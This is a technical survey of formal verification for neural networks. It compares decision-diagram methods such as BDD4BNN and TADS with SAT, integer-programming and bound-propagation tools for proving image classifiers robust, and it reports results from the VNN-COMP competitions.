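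Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, the 2022 journal version of this work, give an example with three inputs and two hidden neurons. The first neuron's rescaled sum is 0.01 × (−x1 + x2 + x3 + 2.7), where each input is +1 or −1. The first three terms add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, and only −3 makes the result negative, so a single agreement is enough. With inputs recoded as 0 and 1, the whole network becomes:

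- h1 is 1 when at least one of NOT x1, x2 and x3 is 1.
- h2 is 1 when at least two of NOT x1, NOT x2 and x3 are 1.
- The network chooses class A when h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, and class B otherwise.

### Passing the region through the layers

Suppose the original input is 1, 1, 1 and the region contains every input within one flip of it.

| Input | h1 | h2 | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
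| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | A |

BDD4BNN finds the two adversarial inputs without listing the region:

1. It builds a diagram for the region.
2. For each neuron in the first layer, it builds the grid diagram and adds a variable for the neuron's output, which must be 1 exactly when the condition holds. It combines all these diagrams and the region using AND.
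3. It removes the input variables with "there exists". This leaves the set of output patterns that the layer produces somewhere in the region, here 1, 0 and 1, 1.
4. It builds the next layer's diagram for these patterns only. Since h1 is always 1 in the example, the condition for class A reduces to NOT h2.
5. It joins the diagrams of the two layers with AND and removes the variables between them, so that the result relates the image directly to the later layer. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for any further layers.
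6. At the last layer it builds a separate diagram for each class, containing the images in the region that the network assigns to that class.

In the example, a counting pass over the diagram for class A gives 2 inputs. The region has 4, so the other 2 are adversarial. Symbolic model checkers use the same operations to compute the states a circuit can reach in one step.

The order in which the program combines neurons also matters. Joining them in pairs, then joining the pairs, and so on keeps the intermediate diagrams smaller than adding one neuron at a time. In the journal version's tests, this was at least 2.5 times faster with standard software. Restricting each layer to the patterns that occur matters even more. Without this restriction, Zhang and colleagues could not compile either of two networks with 100 inputs within eight hours, even for a region of two flips. With it, one took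 less than half a second and the other less than two seconds.

With one diagram per class, the user can see which classes the misclassified images are assigned to. For example, about 15.7 billion 28-by-28 images lie within four pixel flips of one image of a 1, and a network assigns 2,762,267,796 of them to class 2 and the rest to class 1. The user can also check a larger region by allowing a small share of errors. The network for 10-by-10 images makes no errors within two flips of the image of a 0, and if up to 3% of the images may be misclassified, the region can extend to at least six flips.

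### The sizes reached

Zhang and colleagues trained 12 networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after shrinking the images to various sizes and making every pixel black or white. Each compilation could use one processor core for up to eight hours, on a machine with 128 GB of memory.

For the full input space, the program could compile a network with 36 inputs, which took 152.8 million nodes, but 64 inputs took too long. It held 288 nodes in memory with 9 inputs and about 18,000 with 16. None of the four networks it could compile classified more than 29% of the test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

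They tested eight larger networks on regions around an image, using ten images for each network. The program succeeded in every case up to four flips, in 75 of 80 cases at five flips and in 48 of 80 at six. The table shows the average time in seconds for the runs that finished. Its first column lists the number of inputs, then the number of neurons in each layer.

| Network | 4 flips | 5 flips | 6 flips |
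| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64, 10, 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 100, 50, 10 | 109 | 2,293 | 17,811 (5 of 10 finished) |
| 100, 50, 20, 10 | 45 | 1,147 | 12,491 (9 of 10) |
| 100, 50, 30, 30, 10 | 101 | 1,910 | 20,484 (5 of 10) |
| 100, 100, 10 | 653 | 17,399 (9 of 10) | none finished |
| 100, 100, 50, 10 | 1,429 | 17,039 (6 of 10) | none finished |
| 784, 30, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 7 | 12 | 238 |
| 784, 50, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 17 | 403 | 11,058 (9 of 10) |

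For all the networks with 100 inputs, testing every image would have been faster than using decision diagrams. Binarized networks of this size need only a few hundred to a few thousand bitwise operations per image, so an ordinary computer can probably test around ten million images a second. With 100 pixels, there are 1.27 billion images within six flips. Testing them all would take about two minutes, whereas the diagrams took hours or ran out of memory.

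The results for 784 pixels are much better. About 3.2 × 10^14 images lie within six flips of a given image, and testing them all would take about a year at the same rate. For the network with 30 neurons in its first layer, the diagrams took four minutes on average. For eight of the ten images, they also showed that this network makes no errors within six flips.

Even so, 3.2 × 10^14 is a tiny share of the roughly 10^236 possible images. Two people's handwritten 3s usually differ in far more than six pixels, so proofs about small regions around a few images don't cover most realistic inputs. The networks are also weak classifiers. The best of the 12 reached 88.23% test accuracy, whereas ordinary image-recognition networks exceed 99% on the same digits.

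### Why width costs more than depth

In the table, compilation time depends more on the width of the first hidden layer than on the number of layers. Adding two layers to a network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons in its first layer hardly changed the time. Doubling the first layer to 100 neurons made compilation about six times slower at four flips.

The journal version has a clearer comparison, between two networks that both take 784 pixels as input. One has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, and the other has four hidden layers of 50. At four flips, the analysis of the deeper network finished for all ten images, in 74 seconds on average. For the wider network, it finished for only four images and took about three hours each, although that network has half as many hidden neurons.

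The counting rule for OBDDs explains much of this. The program tests a layer's inputs before its outputs. After the inputs, the diagram only has to check that the outputs match the pattern those inputs produce, so it needs a separate node for each pattern that occurs in the region, up to 2^w for a layer of w neurons. Nodes are also hard to share before that point, because the diagram has to track every neuron's count of agreements. Flipping one pixel has the same effect as flipping another only if, for each neuron, both flips change the count in the same direction, which becomes less likely with every neuron added.

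Each pattern in one layer produces exactly one pattern in the next, so adding layers can't increase the number of patterns in the region. A small region also limits that number, which is why the method works for a few flips even when the full input space is too large for it.

### Exact and approximate counts compared

Zhang and colleagues ran BDD4BNN and NPAQ on four networks, using ten images per network and regions of two to four flips. BDD4BNN finished all 120 cases, and NPAQ finished 115. BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster on average over the images, depending on the network and the number of flips.

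BDD4BNN's speed advantage over NPAQ shrinks quickly as the regions grow, at least for networks with 100 inputs. On the network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, NPAQ's average time rose about fourfold with each extra flip, from 271 to 920 to 3,862 seconds. BDD4BNN's rose about thirtyfold, from 0.65 to 23 to 662 seconds. At five flips BDD4BNN took nearly five hours, roughly what NPAQ would take if its trend continued.

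With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of NPAQ's estimates, or 92 of 115, should fall within the allowed range. Zhang and colleagues found that only 89 did. A shortfall of three could be chance, but the two tools also used different definitions of an adversarial input. BDD4BNN counted images that the network assigned to a class other than the true digit, while NPAQ counted images that it assigned to a different class from the original image. The definitions differ whenever the network misclassifies the original.

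The two definitions can give very different counts. For example, the 10-by-10 network misclassifies one image of a 1, and it classifies none of the 5,051 images within two flips as a 1. All 5,051 are therefore adversarial by BDD4BNN's definition. The network assigns 4,006 of them to class 3. If it also assigns the original to class 3, only 1,045 are adversarial by NPAQ's definition.

In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues adopted NPAQ's definition and repeated the comparison with 30 images per network. NPAQ finished 294 of 360 cases, and all its estimates were within 20% of the exact count, although its guarantee allowed errors from −44% to +80%. The earlier discrepancies therefore probably came from the difference in definitions, and NPAQ's estimates appear to be much more accurate than it guarantees. In these tests, speed is a stronger reason than accuracy to use exact counting.

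### More processors and more memory

The journal version also divided the work among up to 39 parallel processes and raised the memory limit to 256 GB. The tests covered 12 networks, including four trained on small pictures of clothing, with ten images for each network. The parallel program solved 119 of 120 cases at four flips and 95 at five, compared with 108 and 69 for the sequential program. Of the 25 cases that failed at five flips, 21 ran out of memory, which extra processors can't fix.

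Analyzing the full input space of the 36-input network took under two minutes instead of three hours, but the analysis of the 64-input network still ran out of time. The largest networks had 784 inputs and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. With 39 processes, the analysis of the digit network of this size finished for nine of ten images with four flips and for two of the ten with five.

The program's speed depends heavily on building the diagrams from the network's layers. Zhang and colleagues also tried building a diagram from the formula that NPAQ generates. For a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, and a region of two flips, that formula had 717,590 variables and 1.3 million clauses, and construction timed out after eight hours. Working from the layers, the program took 0.79 seconds and produced a diagram with 2,994 nodes. Both methods represent the same set of images, but the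 layer-based method discards each layer's variables as soon as it no longer needs them.

Zhang and colleagues planned to extend the method to quantized networks with more than one bit per value. Encoding each activation would then take several Boolean variables, and each neuron's diagram would have to track a weighted sum instead of a count of agreements.

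## Search and bounding methods that store no diagram, 2017 to 2026

BDD4BNN's diagram of a region records the class of every image in it. Deciding whether the region contains an adversarial image takes much less information, and most researchers who verify neural networks have concentrated on this question. Their programs search for an adversarial image, or for a proof that there is none, without recording the class of every image. Hardware verification had made the same shift from diagrams to search around 1999.

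### Binarized networks as formulas

To turn a binarized neuron's condition, that at least k of its n inputs agree with their weights, into a formula for a SAT solver, a program can add a variable c(i, j) that means "at least j of the first i inputs agree", with the rule

c(i, j) = c(i−1, j) OR (input i agrees AND c(i−1, j−1)).

The neuron's output is c(n, k). The variables it depends on correspond to the cells of the grid that forms the neuron's decision diagram, so the formula for one neuron is about as large as its diagram. The formula for a whole layer lists the neurons one after another, so their sizes add up, while in a single diagram for the layer they can multiply. For 100 neurons with 784 inputs and k = 392, the formula needs about 15 million of these variables.

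The formula also requires the image to lie in the region and the network to assign it a wrong class. The solver tries values for some variables and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it records a new clause that rules out the combination of values responsible, which often eliminates many other cases. The search can still take exponential time.

In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues treated the network as a digital circuit and let neurons in the same layer share parts of their counts. They reported that this made it manageable to verify networks with thousands of neurons and inputs. Narodytska and colleagues checked the robustness of image classifiers with a few hundred hidden neurons in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized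 Neural Networks* (2020), Jia and Rinard built a solver that handles "at least k" conditions directly, without extra variables to encode them. They also made the solver's work easier by training networks to have few connections and low thresholds. This gave the first exact robustness results for convolutional binarized networks on handwritten digits and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

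### Integer programming

An integer program maximises a linear formula over variables that must be whole numbers and satisfy linear inequalities. Suppose a neuron's output h should be 1 when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1. Two inequalities are enough:

2h ≤ x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1 + 2h.

The sum must be 2 or 3 if h is 1, and 0 or 1 if h is 0. The program then maximises the lead of a wrong class over the correct one. If the maximum is not positive, the network is robust in the region.

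Solvers first drop the requirement that the variables be whole numbers, because the resulting problem is much easier. Its maximum is at least as large as the true one, so if this maximum is not positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the solver picks a variable and repeats the calculation with it set to 0 and then to 1. This method, called branch and bound, works badly when the first bound is loose, as it often is here. For example, with x1 = 1 and x2 = x3 = 0, h should be 0, but the inequalities also allow h = 0.5. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

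Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, tighten the bound by deriving facts about one layer at a time. If no image in the region can change a neuron's sum by more than 5, and the sum is 8 above the threshold, the neuron's output is always 1 and the integer program can treat it as a constant. They also look for pairs of neuron outputs that cannot occur together, such as two neurons that are never both 1. Finding these facts takes relatively little computation because each calculation involves a single layer.

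They trained nine networks on 28-by-28 greyscale images of digits, with two to four hidden layers and between 200 and 1,100 hidden neurons. The solver had an hour on a desktop computer for each of 445 yes-or-no questions. Adding the derived facts raised the number it answered from 376 to 431, and reduced the typical time from 212 seconds to 25 and the typical number of cases explored from about 9,200 to 7.

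For the largest network, whose first layer has 500 neurons, the average distance at which robustness could be proved rose from 2.17 to 3.88. Distance is the total change in brightness over all pixels, where turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1. A region of size 4 includes every image with up to four changed pixels, as well as images with many slight changes. With up to four flips allowed, BDD4BNN finished for only four of ten images on a network with a single layer of 100 neurons. The networks and computers were different, and the provable distance also depends on how robust a network is. Even so, the integer program worked on a first layer five times as wide, and width is what limits the diagrams.

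Kim and Luedtke describe counting misclassified images as a different problem, and their method doesn't attempt it.

### More than one bit per value

A binarized neuron with 784 inputs counts how many inputs match their weights, which gives 785 possible values. With four-bit weights from −7 to 7 and four-bit activations from 0 to 15, the sum can have up to 164,641 values, and the neuron's output has 16 levels instead of two. For a layer of 50 neurons, the maximum number of output patterns rises from 2^50 to 2^200, and a diagram like BDD4BNN's needs a separate node for every pattern that occurs in the region.

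BDD4BNN depends on small regions, and the regions also grow when pixels have several brightness levels. Verifiers then usually ask whether the class stays the same if every pixel may change slightly. If each of 784 pixels can stay the same or go up or down by one level, the region contains about 10^374 images.

Extra bits are less of a problem in an integer program, because a four-bit value is still one variable with a wider range. *QVIP* (2022), by members of the group that developed BDD4BNN, takes this approach. They wrote that diagram-based methods could hardly be extended to quantized networks, and reported that their integer encoding was about a hundred times faster than earlier methods for such networks.

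Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that verifying quantized networks exactly is PSPACE-hard when the property can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP and is probably much larger. At a fixed precision such as 8 bits, the problem is in NP, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample. The additional hardness comes from allowing extremely long numbers.

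A proof about a network's original weights may not hold once they are rounded. One remedy is to prove the property for every set of weights within the rounding error. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) did this for a digit classifier with five hidden layers, allowing errors in one layer at a time. With errors in the fourth layer as large as those from 8-bit rounding, they proved that 69 of 100 images keep their class, compared with 13 for one earlier method. The proofs cover rounding only in the weights, not in the calculations.

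### Bounds and branches for ReLU networks

Bound propagation finds guaranteed limits on a network's output without trying any inputs. Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Both sums range from −2 to 2, so each neuron's output is between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too loose because no input makes both neurons output 2 at once.

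A better method keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. For a sum z between −2 and 2, the ReLU never rises above the straight line from 0 at z = −2 to 2 at z = 2, which is z/2 + 1. Replacing both neurons with this line gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2.

The two x2 terms cancel, and y is at most 3. This bound is still not enough, so the program splits the problem according to whether a neuron's sum is positive. That neuron becomes exactly linear in each case.

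| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 + x2 is negative, so h1 = 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| x1 + x2 is 0 or more, so h1 = x1 + x2 | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 | 3 | split again |
| the same, and h2 = 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |
| the same, and h2 = x1 − x2 | 2x1 | 2 | proved |

Three cases are enough to prove that y is at most 2, its true maximum. The program can discard each case after proving it.

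The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain neurons, so tight bounds are crucial. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, tightens its bounds by adjusting the lines with gradient ascent and by using the conditions from earlier splits. It runs these calculations on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT combines similar bounds with clause learning, so that a failed combination of neuron states rules out others.

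*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the network is linear once we fix which neurons are active, and a polynomial-time algorithm can then look for a violation. It is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode any formula in clause form. For example, the clause a OR NOT b OR c becomes max(0, b − a − c), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable can rule out values between 0 and 1, since max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

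An NP-hard problem can still have easy instances. In 2025, three tools solved all 100 networks in a benchmark built this way from random formulas with up to 100 variables.

### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared such tools every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

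α,β-CROWN won both of the latest editions of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that NeuralSAT and PyRAT followed it that year, and note that the best tools seem to be converging on bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second, and PyRAT came third.

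The table gives some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2025.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Instances solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | same class after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | same class after small changes to the image | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same class after small changes to the image | 129 of 200 |
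| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same class if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of the brightness range | 125 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ten rules about which turn to advise | 186 of 186 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | same class after small changes to the image | 43 of 45 |

VGG16 is the largest network in either edition. The tool proved 17 of its 18 properties and found a counterexample to the other. It did worse on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters, so parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. These transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of test images correctly. They are hard to verify because attention, which combines information from different parts of the input, multiplies variables together and uses more complicated functions than a ReLU. The benchmark's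 designers had also removed images that a basic form of bound propagation could already handle, as they had for CIFAR-100, so the shares would be higher on ordinary images.

The competition also includes sentence classifiers, but these have only about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that takes 30 of those numbers as input.

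A 2026 benchmark uses networks trained to be easier to verify. While preparing it, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 test cases for up to 1,000 seconds each, and about 5% remained undecided. One of the networks classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the tool proved that 66.0% stay correctly classified if every pixel changes by up to 2/255. A network of the same design meant for changes of up to 8/255 classifies only 57.2% correctly, and the tool proved 35.5% robust to changes of that size. Low accuracy is therefore a bigger problem for such networks than undecided cases.

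### How far to trust the proofs

Some of the answers in the competition are wrong. In 2025, one benchmark contained 50 instances with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof was an error. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had designed this benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT incorrectly reported proofs for 12 instances, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, did so for 18.

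Rounding causes further disagreements. Most of these methods reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks with limited precision, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine and not on another. An earlier version of NNV3 reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances were robust. When the organisers allowed counterexamples a tiny tolerance for rounding, they counted 19 of these results as wrong. Rounding is probably not the only reason, since NNV also has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues made the rules for counterexamples stricter and fixed the software that checks them, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details. A decision diagram of a binarized network avoids this problem if the program calculates the thresholds exactly, because all the later steps only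 involve counting.

### Single answers, complete sets and counts

The networks in the competition are far larger than any that researchers have compiled into a diagram, but the tasks are different. Each instance is one yes-or-no question, usually about a small region around one input. On the binarized traffic-sign networks, all 43 of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples, which don't show how often a network fails. Counting the failures could distinguish a network that fails on one image in a billion from one that fails on one in ten. However, the traffic-sign networks have at least 2,700 inputs, compared with 784 for the largest networks in BDD4BNN's tests.

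Diagrams can also answer several questions, but this advantage is limited because BDD4BNN builds a new diagram for each image and region. Like a solver, it has to start again for the next image. Only a diagram of the full input space avoids this, and for fully connected binarized networks this approach scaled to only 36 inputs.

Some tools that store no diagram can also give more than a yes or no answer. NNV represents sets of values as star sets, which describe a region by a centre, some directions and linear limits on how far to move in each direction. In its exact mode, it splits these sets wherever a ReLU changes between active and inactive, and can return the complete set of inputs that violate a property. A test by Tumlin and colleagues shows how much computation this takes, using 20 ACAS Xu instances for each of two rules, with 15 minutes per instance.

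| Rule and mode | Proved | Violated | Undecided or out of time | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 3, exact sets | 8 | 3 | 9 | 58 seconds |
| Rule 3, approximate sets | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.7 seconds |
| Rule 4, exact sets | 9 | 3 | 8 | 84 seconds |
| Rule 4, approximate sets | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0.9 seconds |

The approximate mode encloses the possible outputs in a simpler, larger set. On these networks, which have only five inputs and 300 neurons, it settled at least as many instances as the exact mode in about a hundredth of the time. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance. Describing every violation therefore takes a lot of computation with star sets as well as with decision diagrams.

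NNV3's probabilistic mode comes closer to quantitative verification. It runs the network on thousands of random inputs and calculates a set that, with at least 99.9% confidence, contains the output for a new random input at least 99.9% of the time. Checking a property of a small object detector this way took about two minutes. Up to one input in a thousand may still violate the property, so the method can estimate reliability under random errors but can't rule out an attack.

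The new version can also verify graph networks, networks that process sequences of varying length, and networks with three-dimensional filters for video and medical scans. It doesn't yet handle attention or models that generate text one token at a time. Other tools do handle attention, as α,β-CROWN's results on the small transformers show.

None of the tool descriptions in the 2025 and 2026 competition reports mentions decision diagrams. The tools rely on bounds, star sets and similar shapes, integer programming, clause learning and sampling. Branch and bound produces a tree of tests on the signs of neurons, much like the tree a decision diagram starts from. But the tools discard finished branches, while a diagram would keep them and merge those that represent the same function.

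## Decision diagrams for ReLU networks with real inputs, 2011 to 2026

A decision diagram can represent a ReLU network exactly if its nodes test linear inequalities, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, and its leaves hold linear functions of the inputs. Such a diagram keeps every case that branch and bound discards, and it doesn't require rounding the weights or restricting the inputs to a few values. However, the merging that keeps an OBDD small rarely works in it.

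### Testing inequalities instead of bits

By 2011, planning researchers had a diagram of this kind, the extended algebraic decision diagram (XADD), which extends the algebraic decision diagram from Boolean to real inputs. *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Discrete and Continuous State MDPs* (Sanner, Delgado and de Barros, 2012) uses it to calculate the best reward a sequence of actions can achieve. In one example, a knapsack with a capacity of 100 already holds a weight of k, and two items weigh x1 and x2. The reward is the weight added. If k is 60 and the items weigh 30 and 20, only one fits, so the best reward is 30. The reward is linear in each case, but the boundary x1 + x2 + k = 100 involves three variables. Earlier exact methods could only handle boundaries that compare one variable with a constant.

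A program takes the maximum of two functions by combining every case of one with every case of the other and adding a test of which is larger. A ReLU is the maximum of a weighted sum and 0, so it splits each case into at most two. XADDs can therefore represent ReLU networks, although Sanner and colleagues used them for planning.

Exact XADDs can grow too large to use. *Bounded Approximate Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Hybrid MDPs* (Vianna, Sanner and de Barros, 2013) shows how to compress them with a guaranteed limit on the error, which sped up planning by about ten times or more. Such a limit could also help with verification. If the compressed function is always within 0.1 of the exact one, proving that it stays below 2.3 also proves that the exact function stays below 2.4.

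A group at TU Dortmund designed a similar diagram, the typed affine decision structure (TADS), specifically for ReLU networks. *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) builds it one neuron at a time. On each path, the algorithm keeps the current layer's values as linear functions of the original inputs. At each neuron, it adds a test of whether the neuron's sum is at least 0. If it is, the sum stays the same, and otherwise it becomes 0.

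The network from the branch-and-bound example has h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2. The root of its decision diagram tests x1 + x2 ≥ 0, and both branches then test x1 − x2 ≥ 0, which gives three tests and four end points.

| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | h1 | h2 | y | Upper limit of y for inputs from −1 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | 2x1 | 2 |
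| yes | no | x1 + x2 | 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| no | yes | 0 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column proves again that y never exceeds 2, and the diagram also describes every input that violates a stricter rule, such as y staying at or below 1. In the first case, the violations are the inputs with x1 above 0.5, which cover an area of 0.75. The second and third cases add 0.25 each, and the fourth adds nothing. The violations therefore fill 1.25 of the square's area of 4, or 31.25%. With real inputs, measuring volumes replaces counting. This is simple for two inputs, but computing exact volumes is #P-hard when there are many.

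### Impossible paths

The inputs of an OBDD are independent bits, so every path has at least one input that follows it. When a diagram tests linear inequalities instead, the inequalities along a path can contradict each other, and then no input follows that path. Schlüter and colleagues give the example of max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1), which equals the distance between x1 and x2. Since x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 have opposite signs unless both are 0, two of the four paths are enough.

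A program can detect an impossible path with linear programming, which decides in polynomial time whether any point satisfies all the inequalities on the path. Schlüter's thesis, *Towards Formal Explainability* (2025), roughly halves the number of these checks by storing, for each reachable node, an input that reaches it. This input must satisfy one of the node's two branches, so only the other branch needs a check. If a path is impossible, all its continuations are too, so the program can delete them.

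Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs, a and b, and seven ReLU neurons in two layers. Testing whether each neuron's sum is negative could produce 2^7 = 128 paths, but only 13 are possible. For instance, in one part of the input space, where 2b is always less than a, two neurons in the second layer have the sums 2a − 2 and a + 2b − 6. If the first sum is negative, a is below 1, so a + 2b is below 2 and the second sum must also be negative.

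Schlüter measured how often impossible paths occur in 3,000 small trained networks, with two to four layers of 5 to 20 neurons. All the network shapes had them, and deeper layers had more. In the first hidden layer, impossible paths can only occur if there are more neurons than inputs, apart from special cases such as the parallel boundaries in the distance example. Deleting impossible paths early removes the most nodes, because a node at level 10 of a 30-level tree can have about a million nodes below it.

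### Why so little merges

In the network with seven neurons, four of the 13 end points hold the constant 0, so merging them removes three and leaves ten end points with different linear functions. The network's designers chose its small whole-number weights by hand. Schlüter considers it very unlikely that two parts of the tree compute the same function when the weights are real numbers set by training.

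Classifiers allow more merging because each leaf only has to store a class. In Schlüter's preliminary experiments, the nodes whose branches both lead to the same class were mostly in the last few levels. Removing these nodes can still be worthwhile because most of a tree's nodes are near the bottom, but the remaining nodes have to represent every boundary between classes.

Unlike an OBDD, a TADS is not unique, because its tests have no fixed order. The inequality for a neuron in a later layer depends on which earlier neurons are active, so a network with N neurons can produce on the order of 2^N different tests. According to Schlüter and colleagues, putting all these tests in one fixed order would typically make the diagram's size doubly exponential in N.

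To compare two networks, a program therefore subtracts one diagram from the other and checks whether the result is 0 everywhere. The work grows with the product of the diagrams' sizes. Schlüter and colleagues did this for two small networks they had trained to compute a continuous version of exclusive-or. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the input square. The same calculation could show exactly how much rounding a network's weights changes its output, if both diagrams fit in memory.

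### How many linear functions a network can have

A diagram that returns the network's exact output needs at least one terminal node for each distinct linear function the network computes. Changing the order of tests or the merging rule cannot reduce this minimum.

The sum of each neuron in the first layer is 0 along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, use the fact that N hyperplanes divide a space of n dimensions into at most

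C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + ... + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. For 32 neurons and two inputs, this is 1 + 32 + 496 = 529, compared with 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, combinations of active and inactive neurons. But if there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2^N and gives no saving. A first layer of 50 neurons that reads 784 pixels can have 2^50 regions, about 10^15.

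The next layer can divide each of these regions again, so the limit for the whole network is the product of the limits for its layers. A network with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons has at most 529 × 529 = 279,841 regions.

Some networks come close to such limits by folding the input space. For an input x between 0 and 1, the function 2 × max(0, x) − 4 × max(0, x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it to its own output produces two such peaks, and L applications produce 2^L linear pieces, all with different linear functions. Twenty layers of two neurons each give 1,048,576 pieces, so any diagram of that network needs over a million end points. The same 40 neurons in a single layer give at most 41 pieces.

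Montúfar and colleagues generalised this construction in 2014. They showed that some networks with n inputs and L layers of w neurons, where w is at least n, have at least

⌊w/n⌋^(n(L−1)) × (C(w, 0) + ... + C(w, n))

regions, where ⌊w/n⌋ is w/n rounded down. For two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, this is 16² × 529 = 135,424. The number grows exponentially with depth.

Hanin and Rolnick replied in 2019 that typical networks do not fold space this efficiently. As Schlüter recounts, they showed that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. For networks with random weights, as at the start of training, their bound on the average number of regions in a fixed volume is (cN)^n/n!, where N is the total number of neurons and c is a constant independent of depth. They found similar growth during training.

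If c is 1, this gives 64²/2 = 2,048 regions for the network with two layers of 32 neurons, about 1/66 of Montúfar's number. That is close to the 2,081 regions that the 64 neurons could produce if each cut the input space along one straight line.

The bound helps diagrams only when there are few inputs, because the number of inputs, n, is in the exponent. With 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, it gives about 2.8 × 10^23 regions. Images usually have too many inputs for the bound to be useful.

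### The networks compiled so far

Schlüter compiled a network with 40 ReLU neurons in four layers, trained on the Adult income dataset, into decision diagrams. He kept only the six numeric features and sex, and the network classified 83.5% of the test cases correctly. For each diagram, he fixed the person's sex and limited each numeric feature to within one standard deviation of its mean. The diagram for men had 81,803 nodes and the diagram for women had 10,789. A tree that splits on every neuron would have about 2.2 trillion.

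Subtracting one diagram from the other gave a third with 808,713 nodes, which identifies every input in the region where changing only the person's sex changes the prediction. Schlüter found that this was true of about 13% of the people in the test data. For one of them, he varied age and weekly working hours while keeping the other features fixed, and sex changed the prediction in 72% of the resulting area.

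Schlüter compiled a network that classifies 784-pixel pictures of clothing, but only on two-dimensional slices of the input space. The network had 45 neurons in three layers. Each slice passed through an adversarial image and was spanned by the direction of the attack and the direction in which the dataset varies most. The network effectively has only two inputs on a slice, so the diagram stays small. The slices showed large areas in which the network misclassified recognisable clothes, such as a coat that it classified as a bag or trousers. They can't rule out errors in the rest of the space.

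To verify robustness, the diagram must cover every input in a region around an image. In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) put the inequalities that define the region at the top of the diagram, then delete the paths that no input in the region can follow. The network is robust in that region if all remaining paths end in the same class. They report that this method typically does not scale to handwritten digits, because the number of paths still grows exponentially.

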